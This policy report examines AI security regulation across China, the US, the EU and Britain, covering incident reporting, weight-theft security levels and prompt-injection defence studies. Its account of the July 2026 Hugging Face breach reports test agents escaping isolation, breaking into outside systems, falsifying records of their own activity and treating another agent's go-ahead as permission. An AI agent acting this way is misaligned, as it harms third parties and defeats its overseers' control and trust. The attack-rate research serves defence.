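During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence". These are political commitments, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

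In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Ten days later, after Trump and Xi had met again in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

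| Subject | Where it appears | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Statements by both governments, September 2026 | Written commitment |
| Channel for AI incidents | Statements by both governments, September 2026 | Written commitment |
| Exchanging methods of testing models before release | Bessent's speech, 10 November | One side's expectation |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview with CNBC, 20 November | One side's account |

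The incident channel is the part most relevant to AI security, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the public statements do not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The channel would be easiest to use when both countries face the same outside threat, such as a criminal group that has taken over a widely used AI agent. It would be harder to use if an American laboratory found that somebody had copied its model weights and suspected Chinese intelligence, because the warning would go to the government under suspicion.

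The politics are also discouraging. In the interview where he announced the military understanding, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them. In Shenzhen, Xi called for human control of AI while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### How far national rules overlap

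Digital Policy Alert (2024), a group that tracks digital regulation, compared eleven AI rulebooks with the OECD principles and warned that differing rules could split the world market into regional blocs.

This kind of comparison can show that many countries have a rule on the same subject, but it is less suited to showing whether one piece of work would satisfy all of them. For example, China, the EU and South Korea all require some providers to manage risks, but only China requires them to include the risk that a chatbot will harm "the national image". The 10,000-word keyword list is also required only in China. South Korea and the EU require human oversight of systems that China's GB/T 45654 doesn't single out in the same way.

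### What divergence costs a company

Suppose the software firm behind the furniture retailer's assistant develops a general chatbot and offers it to the public in Berlin, Singapore, Seoul and Shanghai. In Berlin, the chatbot is probably not high-risk, so the AI Act's main requirement is transparency. In Singapore, the guidelines are voluntary. In Seoul, the firm must tell users that they are dealing with AI. In Shanghai, it may need three question banks in every language the chatbot supports, staff to keep them up to date, and a decision from the CAC before it can launch.

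Most of this work costs about the same whether the chatbot has a thousand users or ten million. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) argues that duplicated assessments and inconsistent paperwork act as a trade barrier, which hurts small firms most and benefits large incumbents. A 12-person firm might stay out of Shanghai. Differing rules can also weaken security if the specialist who should be testing the chatbot against hidden instructions spends the month filling in forms. But a second regulator may catch a problem the first missed, so some of the duplication is worth paying for.

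### Can one standard stand in for another?

A mapping, or "crosswalk", lists which clauses of one standard correspond to which clauses of another. NIST and Singapore's media regulator published one in 2023 for NIST's AI risk framework and AI Verify, Singapore's testing toolkit. For the chatbot firm, part of a mapping between the Chinese standard and ETSI's might look like this:

| Subject | GB/T 45654 | EN 304 223 | Can the firm reuse its work? |
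|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of web data | Collection records required; assessors look for dates and sources | Origin must be documented; address and date only recommended | From China to Europe, yes; the other way, only if it followed the recommendation |
| Attacks through inputs | Continuous monitoring required | Logging required; analysing logs only recommended | From China to Europe, mostly |
| Major updates | New safety assessment required | Repeat security testing only recommended | In part, because the Chinese assessment is mainly about content |
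| Model components passed to others | No matching duty | Cryptographic fingerprints required | No |
| Forbidden content | At least 90% of answers acceptable | No matching duty | No |

The Chinese standard is stricter on three of these five subjects. A firm that keeps dated records of its web data for the CAC can show the same records to a European customer, which saves work. But the firm still has to meet the duties that appear in only one column, and a regulator need not accept a lower threshold because another country has set it.

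Wasi and colleagues see a precedent in ISO/IEC 27001, which gave companies a practical way to comply with the EU's data protection law. They accept that this approach will not transfer fully to AI, because a model may respond differently to a prompt that nobody tried during certification.

They propose a machine-readable label that would stay with an AI system and give the same facts in every country, covering bias, energy use and the origin of data. Possible extensions include security fields on how the developer filtered its data and checked it for poisoning. Each country would set its own legal thresholds, so the chatbot firm could fill in the label once and still pass in one market and fail in another. They expect such labels to spread through purchasing, which seems more realistic than a treaty. Lists of software components spread this way after the US government began to demand them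 from suppliers.

Mutual recognition saves a company more work than a mapping, because one country accepts the other's test result. Singapore has such agreements with Finland and Germany for security labels on smart home devices. These agreements work because the labels draw on the same ETSI standard for consumer devices, and a laboratory in either country can check whether a camera has a default password. No comparable test exists for prompt injection, so regulators will have no common result to recognise until laboratories agree on how to attack a chatbot and how many failures to allow.

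## Do the rules cover stolen models and AI agents?

The rules only partly cover stolen models and AI agents. European law requires the largest developers to protect their model weights, but each developer largely decides which attackers to defend against. AI agents fall under the general rules for AI systems, which work best when someone can specify in advance what a system will do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and California's authorities concluded that the state's AI safety law did not require a report of the incident.

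### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. It lists 38 ways to attack a company that holds valuable weights and sets out five levels of security. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker a company should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
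|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The best state hackers on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

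The same intelligence service can be a level 4 or a level 5 attacker, depending on how badly it wants the weights. The lower levels of protection consist largely of good corporate security, while the upper ones need specialised hardware and strict limits on which people and programs can reach the weights. RAND expected that protecting against the most capable states would take years of investment.

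### What the laboratories claim

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous ability a model might gain, rising to level 4 for a model that could automate AI research. These levels are targets and don't show what the company has achieved. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminal groups and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that single out the company. That target is roughly equivalent to RAND's level 3 without the protection against insiders.

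There is little outside evidence to check such statements against. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what AI security needs most. Methods for auditing AI companies came seventh for importance, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming came second for cost-effectiveness. Irregular sells both services, so its staff have an interest in that result. Still, if the field has not yet agreed on how to audit a laboratory, regulators and customers have to rely mostly on what the laboratory tells them.

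The measure the experts ranked most important was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. They also ranked hardware that protects weights while a model is running highly. A company may be unable to justify such measures commercially, so Gekker and colleagues want governments to share the cost and pass on classified warnings about attackers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July the company's own agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The account does not mention any theft of weights, and the agents started inside OpenAI's network, so this was not a test against a RAND level. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. RAND measured attackers in people, months and dollars. A criminal gang with several hundred capable agents may be able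 to do the work of a larger group. If so, a company could keep all its defences and still drop to a lower RAND level.

### Theft in European and Californian law

None of the laws or standards described so far requires a particular RAND level. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest, because its minimum list of attackers (outsiders who don't work for a state, and insiders) resembles the one for level 3.

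The rules on reporting a theft differ more. The European Commission's guidelines give copying model weights out of a secure environment as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, which a provider should report. Under California's SB 53, a developer may not have to report a theft if the thief only copies the weights. The amendments proposed alongside LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* would close this gap.

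### Why agents strain rules written for a single model

The EU's AI Act does not define AI agents, but it does apply to them. Its definition of an AI system includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy", and Nannini and colleagues consider this broad definition deliberate, since it needs less updating. The Act's duties are difficult to apply to agents. Nannini and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the Act assumes separate products with stable risks and fixed roles for the companies involved.

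Suppose an employer uses an AI agent to arrange business trips. The agent reads employees' emails, searches for flights, pays with a company card and leaves the hotel booking to a second AI agent belonging to a travel firm.

The employer should give the agent only the access it needs. That is fairly simple for a payroll program, which takes the same steps every month. It is harder for the travel agent, which chooses its own steps and may need a different website or tool for each trip. Nannini and colleagues stress limits that operate outside the language model, such as a separate program that blocks any payment above £500.

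Identity is another problem. If the agent logs in with an employee's account, the records will show that the employee bought the ticket. An investigator then can't tell whether the employee, the agent or someone who had hijacked the agent made the purchase. Giving the agent its own account would help, provided that someone records who authorised the agent and closes the account when the job is over.

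The chain of tools also makes testing harder. Even if the email service, the language model, the payment system and the travel firm's agent each pass a security test, together they let a stranger's email reach a tool that can spend money. No single supplier is responsible for that combination, so Nannini and colleagues advise the agent's provider to start with a full inventory of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

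Agents can also change after their release, because they may store memories and adjust their plans. Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system can require a new conformity assessment. That rule is easier to apply to a new version than to an agent whose behavior changes gradually. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its provider can't trace such changes.

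### Guidance on agents

Nannini and colleagues found that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had still published nothing specific to agents. They also cite a report in which The Future Society, a policy organisation, predicted that European standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

Britain's national cyber agency, the NCSC, has recommended outside restrictions that would suit the travel agent. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency went further in October 2025 with a draft addendum on agents to its guidelines. The addendum, which is voluntary like the main guidelines, advises organisations to map an agent's workflow and look for the risks at each step. This is a good way to find how a stranger's email could lead the agent to misuse the company card.

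In the United States, CAISI asked the public in January 2026 how to secure AI agents, and in February it launched an initiative on agent standards. That month, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how existing identity and authorisation methods, used for logging in and granting access, could work for agents. Adapting these methods would probably be faster than inventing new ones, but the paper is only the start of a project.

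### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents in the test were supposed to work alone, without internet access. But they found ways to communicate with one another, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also reached accounts or systems belonging to customers of two other services. According to LawAI, about 1,200 agents were involved, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

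No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from that group. Most agents already had an answer that would have passed but wrongly believed they needed more, so the break-in did not raise their scores. Some agents refused to join in after recognising that the activity was unethical.

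OpenAI had several chances to intervene:

- In late May an internal team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident, removed the agents' access and allowed testing to resume. The leaders in charge did not know how significant the earlier communication was.

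The breach of Hugging Face began within a week of that last decision. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

The breach mainly involved an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale on 9 July, also took part. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards in its public products, partly because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running either. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

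### A European report that depended on the details

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", so OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. LawAI argues that the legal basis for this report was surprisingly weak. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits a hacked website, and "property" in the Act appears to mean physical things.

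The Commission's guidelines fill this gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches, and the Code of Practice does much the same, though neither document binds a court. LawAI finds the Commission's reading persuasive because reporting is meant to tell regulators about dangerous models, and a model that attacks other people's computers is surely dangerous.

The Act may not cover the internal model, because the Act generally applies to models on the EU market and this one was never for sale. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement gave the incident a firmer link to the Act, so OpenAI had good reason to include the internal model in its report. If the internal model had acted alone, a provider could have argued that it had no obligations to the AI Office.

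Another incident shows that the doubt has consequences. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had not formally reported the incident.

The AI Office can request information from companies before they come forward. It sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details about security incidents in their cybersecurity tests. But a regulator can only ask about incidents it has some reason to suspect.

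### Why California's law did not apply

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user," but only if this could lead to many deaths or serious injuries, or to enormous damage.

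SB 53 has four categories of reportable incident. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or injury, and a third category covers catastrophic harm. The fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, arguably came closest to applying, because some agents falsified records of their own activity, according to LawAI. However, the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is hard to judge. It is also not publicly known whether OpenAI trained its internal model with enough computation for the law to cover it.

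After its own cybersecurity incidents, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A state executive order now directs officials to recommend a new definition of a critical safety incident that includes loss of control. LawAI proposes making an escape, an autonomous cyberattack or a theft of unreleased weights reportable as soon as it happens. This would be much easier to apply than the present test, because a developer can usually tell that its model has attacked somebody but can only guess at the risk of catastrophe.

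### The attorneys general

US states turned to older laws instead. On 3 August, 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records and suggested it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. According to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, Alabama then issued a subpoena on 20 August, and California announced an investigation in early September and issued a subpoena on 30 September.

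The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI's account contradicts this. The difference matters because many AI rules apply only after a company puts a model on the market.

California sued on 16 November under its unfair competition law and the old doctrine of public nuisance, which covers activities that endanger the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised close supervision while testing dangerous models without it. It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give investigators the details.

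The complaint and OpenAI's published account also differ on how OpenAI learned of the breach. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's account, its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company then contacted Hugging Face. Even by that account, the alert came three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

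OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It complained that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. This is partly true, since Dempsey mentions reports of similar behaviour by other companies' models. But if every laboratory has the problem, that is a better reason to sue the others as well than to drop the case against OpenAI.

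*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order against the unfair practices, compensation for those who lost money, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A court could count the violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more than a penalty of that size.

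General laws are already in force when something unexpected happens, but they give companies less guidance on what to do beforehand. A deception claim depends on what the company promised, so a laboratory that had said nothing about its safeguards would be harder to sue for deception. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise, but the court has yet to decide whether it applies to an AI test.

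### Old security practice or new rules for agents?

In *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, McKinney and Python (2026) argue that AI companies could have prevented the recent breaches with long-established security practices. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, they criticise the companies for testing frontier AI on internet-connected systems with poor monitoring.

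OpenAI's account supports much of this. After the breach, OpenAI separated its test systems more thoroughly, restricted internet access and clarified who can halt a test. None of these ideas is new. Security engineers have long run untrusted programs in isolation, and an alert about intruders should reach someone with the authority to stop the work. Existing standards already contain some of these ideas. For example, ETSI's voluntary EN 304 223 requires limited permissions and plans for incidents.

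The case for separate rules begins with how the agents behaved in the test environment. They found previously unknown software flaws, so installing patches promptly would not have stopped them, and they shared each discovery with hundreds of other agents. OpenAI concluded, CyberScoop reports, that this was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend) as of security. In later tests, the instructions and controls in ChatGPT made a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Ordinary security standards have no equivalent measures, because a conventional program does not look for another way in when its task proves impossible.

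EFF is probably right about this particular breach. Better isolation, or a decision to stop in June, might well have prevented it, and legislators could require both without waiting for new research. OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No AI-specific rule described so far sets a similar time limit.

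But isolation is less help once an agent is put to work, since an AI agent that books flights needs internet access. Rules for working agents also have to settle who may give them orders. During the July breach, one agent hesitated because attacking Hugging Face seemed unauthorised. Another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, and the first agent treated this as permission.

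## Does following a standard make an AI system harder to attack?

Following a standard probably makes an AI system harder to attack, but nobody has shown by how much. A standard can reduce successful attacks only if organisations adopt it, if someone can check that they comply, and if complying keeps attackers out. There are reasonable figures on adoption, at least for Britain. Checking compliance is hard because the law seldom defines what a system has to withstand. No controlled study has compared attacks on AI systems that follow a security standard with attacks on similar systems that don't.

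### How many organisations have adopted one?

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) covered 2,112 British businesses between August and December 2025. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices for managing the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans. A firm whose only practice was a rule against pasting customer records into a chatbot could have answered yes, so the share that follows a full AI security standard must be well below 24%.

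GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 96,709 certificates worldwide for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, but has no entry for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. NovelVista, a training company, cites industry estimates that about 350 organisations held a 42001 certificate by mid-2026 and notes that ISO keeps no official count. NovelVista is a weak source, but the certification company BSI (2026) also wrote in April that only "a small number" of organisations had one.

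The auditors started late. ISO (2025) published its requirements for bodies that certify companies to ISO 42001 only in July 2025, and Britain's accreditation service accredited BSI in January 2026, according to the think tank CEPA.

Far more organisations draw on a standard than pay for an audit. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 36% of respondents cited ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence on their responsible-AI practices, and 33% cited NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The share of businesses with no responsible-AI policies fell from 24% to 11%. That figure looks much better than the British result, but such policies also cover fairness, privacy and other matters, so a company can have one and still do nothing about poisoned data.

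### Robust in what respect, and against what?

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can measure robustness until they have decided which part of a system's performance must stay stable, and under which disturbances.

Which errors matter most depends on what the system is used for. A filter that chooses videos for children should almost never let a harmful one through, even if it also blocks some harmless ones. A shop that uses AI to spot thieves may accept false alarms as long as the system catches most thieves. An attack that makes both systems raise more false alarms would be a nuisance for parents and might not bother the shop.

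The disturbances also differ, even between similar systems. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of AI that reads medical images. In one, researchers tested a kidney cancer classifier against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis classifier on Chinese X-rays and tested it on American ones. Both teams measured the drop in the same performance score, so both could report a figure for robustness. But a hospital worried about attackers couldn't use the tuberculosis figure, because it doesn't measure resistance to attack.

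The Act sets no thresholds, and the draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, probably lets providers set many of their own. Tamponi and colleagues expect general standards to leave providers so much room for interpretation that some will comply only superficially.

There may be a limit to what any standard can settle here. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) examine the Act's similar demand for "appropriate" accuracy in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* They describe a skin cancer app that claims to be 99.8% accurate, but melanoma is so rare that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. Choosing a metric and a pass mark means deciding which errors matter most. They expect standards to prescribe a procedure but leave that decision to providers, most of whom assess themselves.

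In security, too, more testing can help the furniture retailer measure more precisely how often malicious receipts fool its assistant, but it cannot determine what rate is acceptable.

### Self-certifying an art installation

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) fully assessed one system, RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's facial expression. They rebuilt its emotion-recognition model, assessed it with a catalogue of questions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, improved it, and assessed it again.

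The first version of the model chose correctly among four emotions about 54% of the time. The original documentation reported little beyond this sort of accuracy figure. When the team tested the model, they found that its average confidence was only about 27%, barely above the 25% of an even guess. They then trained a larger model on more varied faces, which raised accuracy to 68% and confidence to 79%. An assessor who had read only the documentation would have missed the low confidence, which is a good reason for standards to require tests as well as documents.

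The second version passed, but this depended on the team's own judgements. Accuracy was only 46% for people aged 70 and over, which the team accepted because older people were not the installation's main audience. The team also counted the rise in confidence as an improvement, although a model that is 79% confident and 68% accurate is probably overconfident.

Autischer and colleagues assessed reliability and fairness but left out the catalogue's section on security. Their result is useful evidence about how self-assessment works, not about resistance to attack. It also covers only one system, assessed by the people who built it. Passing the assessment did not establish compliance with the AI Act, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard.

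### Defences against attackers who adapt

Evidence on individual defences is much better, especially for defences against prompt injection. The results depend heavily on whether testers use a fixed list of attacks or let the attacker learn from each failure, as a real attacker would.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven AI agents on 1,024 tasks. The fixed attacks succeeded on between 0.5% and 4% of tasks. When the attacker could adapt and had up to 64 attempts at each task, the range rose to between 31% and 95%. These are the success rates for four of the agents:

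| Model behind the agent | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Adaptive attacks that only affect an answer | Adaptive attacks that change something in an application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |

GPT-5.5 had the best score of all seven agents against fixed attacks, but adaptive attackers succeeded against it twice as often as against Sonnet 5. A buyer who compared only the fixed scores would have picked the weaker product. The last two columns also matter because a shop can usually tolerate a wrong answer about delivery times more easily than an unauthorised refund.

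Newer models have not solved the problem. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had a limited number of tries, and 66% when the attacker had the largest budget. A standard with a pass mark for prompt injection would therefore have to specify how persistent the test attacker is.

Tests that use only fixed attacks overstate how much a defence protects a model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, averaged across a range of defences on one small model, fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and adaptive attacks 41.8%.

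Defences outside the model did better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups, and every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that adaptive attacks on another external defence succeeded 2.6% of the time, slightly less often than standard attacks.

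These two results are narrow. Stopping a secret from leaking is probably easier than judging whether a refund is genuine, and the second evaluation used only one hand-written adaptive attack. Still, the results support the NCSC's advice to put ordinary restrictions around a model, such as the limited permissions that EN 304 223 requires.

### The evidence from Cyber Essentials

The AI standards are too new to have a track record, so the best evidence comes from older schemes. Cyber Essentials is a certificate backed by the British government that covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, malware protection and prompt software updates. For the ordinary certificate, organisations assess themselves and an outside body verifies their answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing.

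DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) cites insurance data from 2022, in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. On the day the evaluation came out, the cybersecurity minister put the figure at 92%, citing "recent insurance data" (UK government, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*). Either figure would mean a large benefit if certification caused the difference.

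Certification may not be the reason certified firms make fewer insurance claims. A firm that seeks a certificate probably already updates its software and trains its staff, so it might have made fewer claims anyway. DSIT concedes that certified organisations "may be more predisposed to being cyber secure", and many of them thought they would have introduced the controls without the scheme. Claims are also an imperfect measure of attacks, since a firm claims only when an attack succeeds, costs enough and falls within the policy.

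A harmful incident can also lead an organisation to adopt security controls. The *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (UK government, 2026) follows the same medium and large organisations over time. Those that had suffered a harmful incident later gained the full set of five controls at 2.5 times the rate at which they lost it, compared with 1.1 times for those with no incident. In a simple comparison, many recent victims would therefore appear among the well-protected firms, making the controls look less useful than they are. The survey found no such pattern for certificates, so it probably explains little of the insurance figures.

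Technical tests avoid the bias that arises when firms choose whether to join. DSIT's evaluation cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the five controls dealt with 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. This is good evidence that the controls work against common attacks, but it doesn't apply well to AI, because no software update yet removes the risk of prompt injection.

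A certificate for good management is even weaker evidence of security. In DSIT's survey, 42% of the 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the five basic controls, though the sample is small.

The closest evidence for AI is a survey described in IAPP's *A view from DC can AI governance catch up to innovation*. The share of organisations that credited their responsible-AI policies with a drop in AI incidents was eight percentage points higher than in 2024. The organisations were reporting their own impressions, and "AI incidents" can include more than attacks. A government could get much better evidence by offering free security assessments to a random half of the firms that apply, then running the same attacks on both groups' systems.

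### Responsibility and comparable demands

Supporters can reply that standards can help in ways other than lowering the attack rate. CEPA explains that ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assign responsibility, document its decisions and respond when problems emerge. A named person with a clear duty to stop OpenAI's test after the June alert might have prevented the Hugging Face breach, though certification cannot guarantee good judgement.

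Standards also let buyers ask every supplier for the same evidence. In DSIT's survey of 606 current and former Cyber Essentials holders, 61% said they were more likely to choose a certified supplier, and 48% said that a supplier's certificate saved them time on security checks. The furniture retailer could likewise ask three chatbot firms for their evidence under EN 304 223, instead of comparing their sales brochures. This would help small buyers most, because they are unlikely to have anyone who could write good questions about AI security.

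Demand from buyers can also spread a scheme that few firms would join on their own. The Record reported that by February 2024, nearly ten years after Cyber Essentials launched, just over 31,000 of Britain's more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate. DSIT and the Home Office found that 26% of large businesses required their suppliers to have one in 2025/2026, up from 10% a year earlier.

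But buyers can compare only what a certificate covers, so the retailer should also ask how each chatbot performed against attackers who adapt, and how many attempts those attackers had. The retailer then has to act on the answers. One medium-sized firm told the government's interviewers that it had noticed its new customer-management system did not support multi-factor authentication, but adopted the system anyway.

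## Why do rules fall behind the technology?

Rules on AI fall behind the technology because nobody knows at first what to require of it, and once people do know, agreeing on a text and giving it legal force can take years. The European Union met both problems with its AI Act. The standards meant to explain the duties for high-risk systems were so late that legislators postponed the duties, and the postponement took effect six days before the original deadline.

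### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem of missing knowledge that became known as Collingridge's dilemma. As *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, a government can still change the course of a technology early on, but cannot yet tell what the effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is costly.

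Prompt injection fits this pattern. The AI Act's list of attacks, first drafted in 2021, leaves it out. The danger became obvious only after companies had connected language models to inboxes, documents and payment systems. By then many products depended on these models, and their makers had no safer design to switch to.

The pacing problem is the tendency of law and regulation to change more slowly than the technology they govern. Carvão and colleagues cite a 2011 work by Gary Marchant and others for the term. They describe the problem as structural, meaning it comes from how legal institutions work and would remain even if every official did a good job.

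Collingridge's dilemma leaves legislators unsure what a law should say, and the pacing problem means that passing one can take years. Solving one problem would not solve the other, and with AI each makes the other worse. Legislators who wait for evidence start the slow process later, while those who start early have to guess what the technology will look like by the time the law passes.

### How long recent documents took

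| Document | Starting point | Milestone | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Project began in 2022 | Published 14 October 2026 | About four years |
| EN 304 223 | British Code published 31 January 2025 | Adopted as a European standard in December 2025 | Under 11 months |
| prEN 18282 | Project began 5 November 2024 | Reached public enquiry 7 May 2026 | 18 months |
| EN 18286 | Commission's first request, May 2023 | Cited in the *Official Journal*, October 2026 | About three years and five months |
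| Digital Omnibus on AI | Proposed 19 November 2025 | In force 27 July 2026 | About eight months |

EN 304 223 looks fast partly because its development time is measured from a finished British text. That text built on the NCSC and CISA guidelines of November 2023, and the standard took about two years if measured from those guidelines.

Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in the year ChatGPT appeared. According to ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a post on IsecT's website, an ISO standard usually takes three years or more, while AI security risks and controls change daily. The project would probably have needed an extension under the 36-month limit that ISO and IEC now apply.

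The European cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, took 18 months to reach public enquiry, though the plan allowed less than ten. DIN dates the start of the project to 5 November 2024, and iTeh Standards gives 27 August 2025 as the date the draft was due to go to enquiry.

AI can change a lot during a delay like that. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The draft was late by 8.3 months, from 27 August 2025 to 7 May 2026. If that rate held throughout, the length doubled about 2.3 times over the delay, a roughly fivefold increase, for example from two hours to ten.

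METR's start and end points suggest a slightly slower pace. The task length was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, which is a doubling every 4.2 months and roughly a fourfold rise during the slip. This comparison is loose because the later figure comes from new and harder tasks.

Either way, the calculation measures software tasks, not security risk. The danger from a poisoned training set depends on who can reach the data and how well the firm guards it, so it did not grow fivefold in those months. But an agent that can finish a ten-hour job takes many more steps than one that can finish a two-hour job, and each step could expose it to a hidden instruction.

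### Writing down what nobody knows yet

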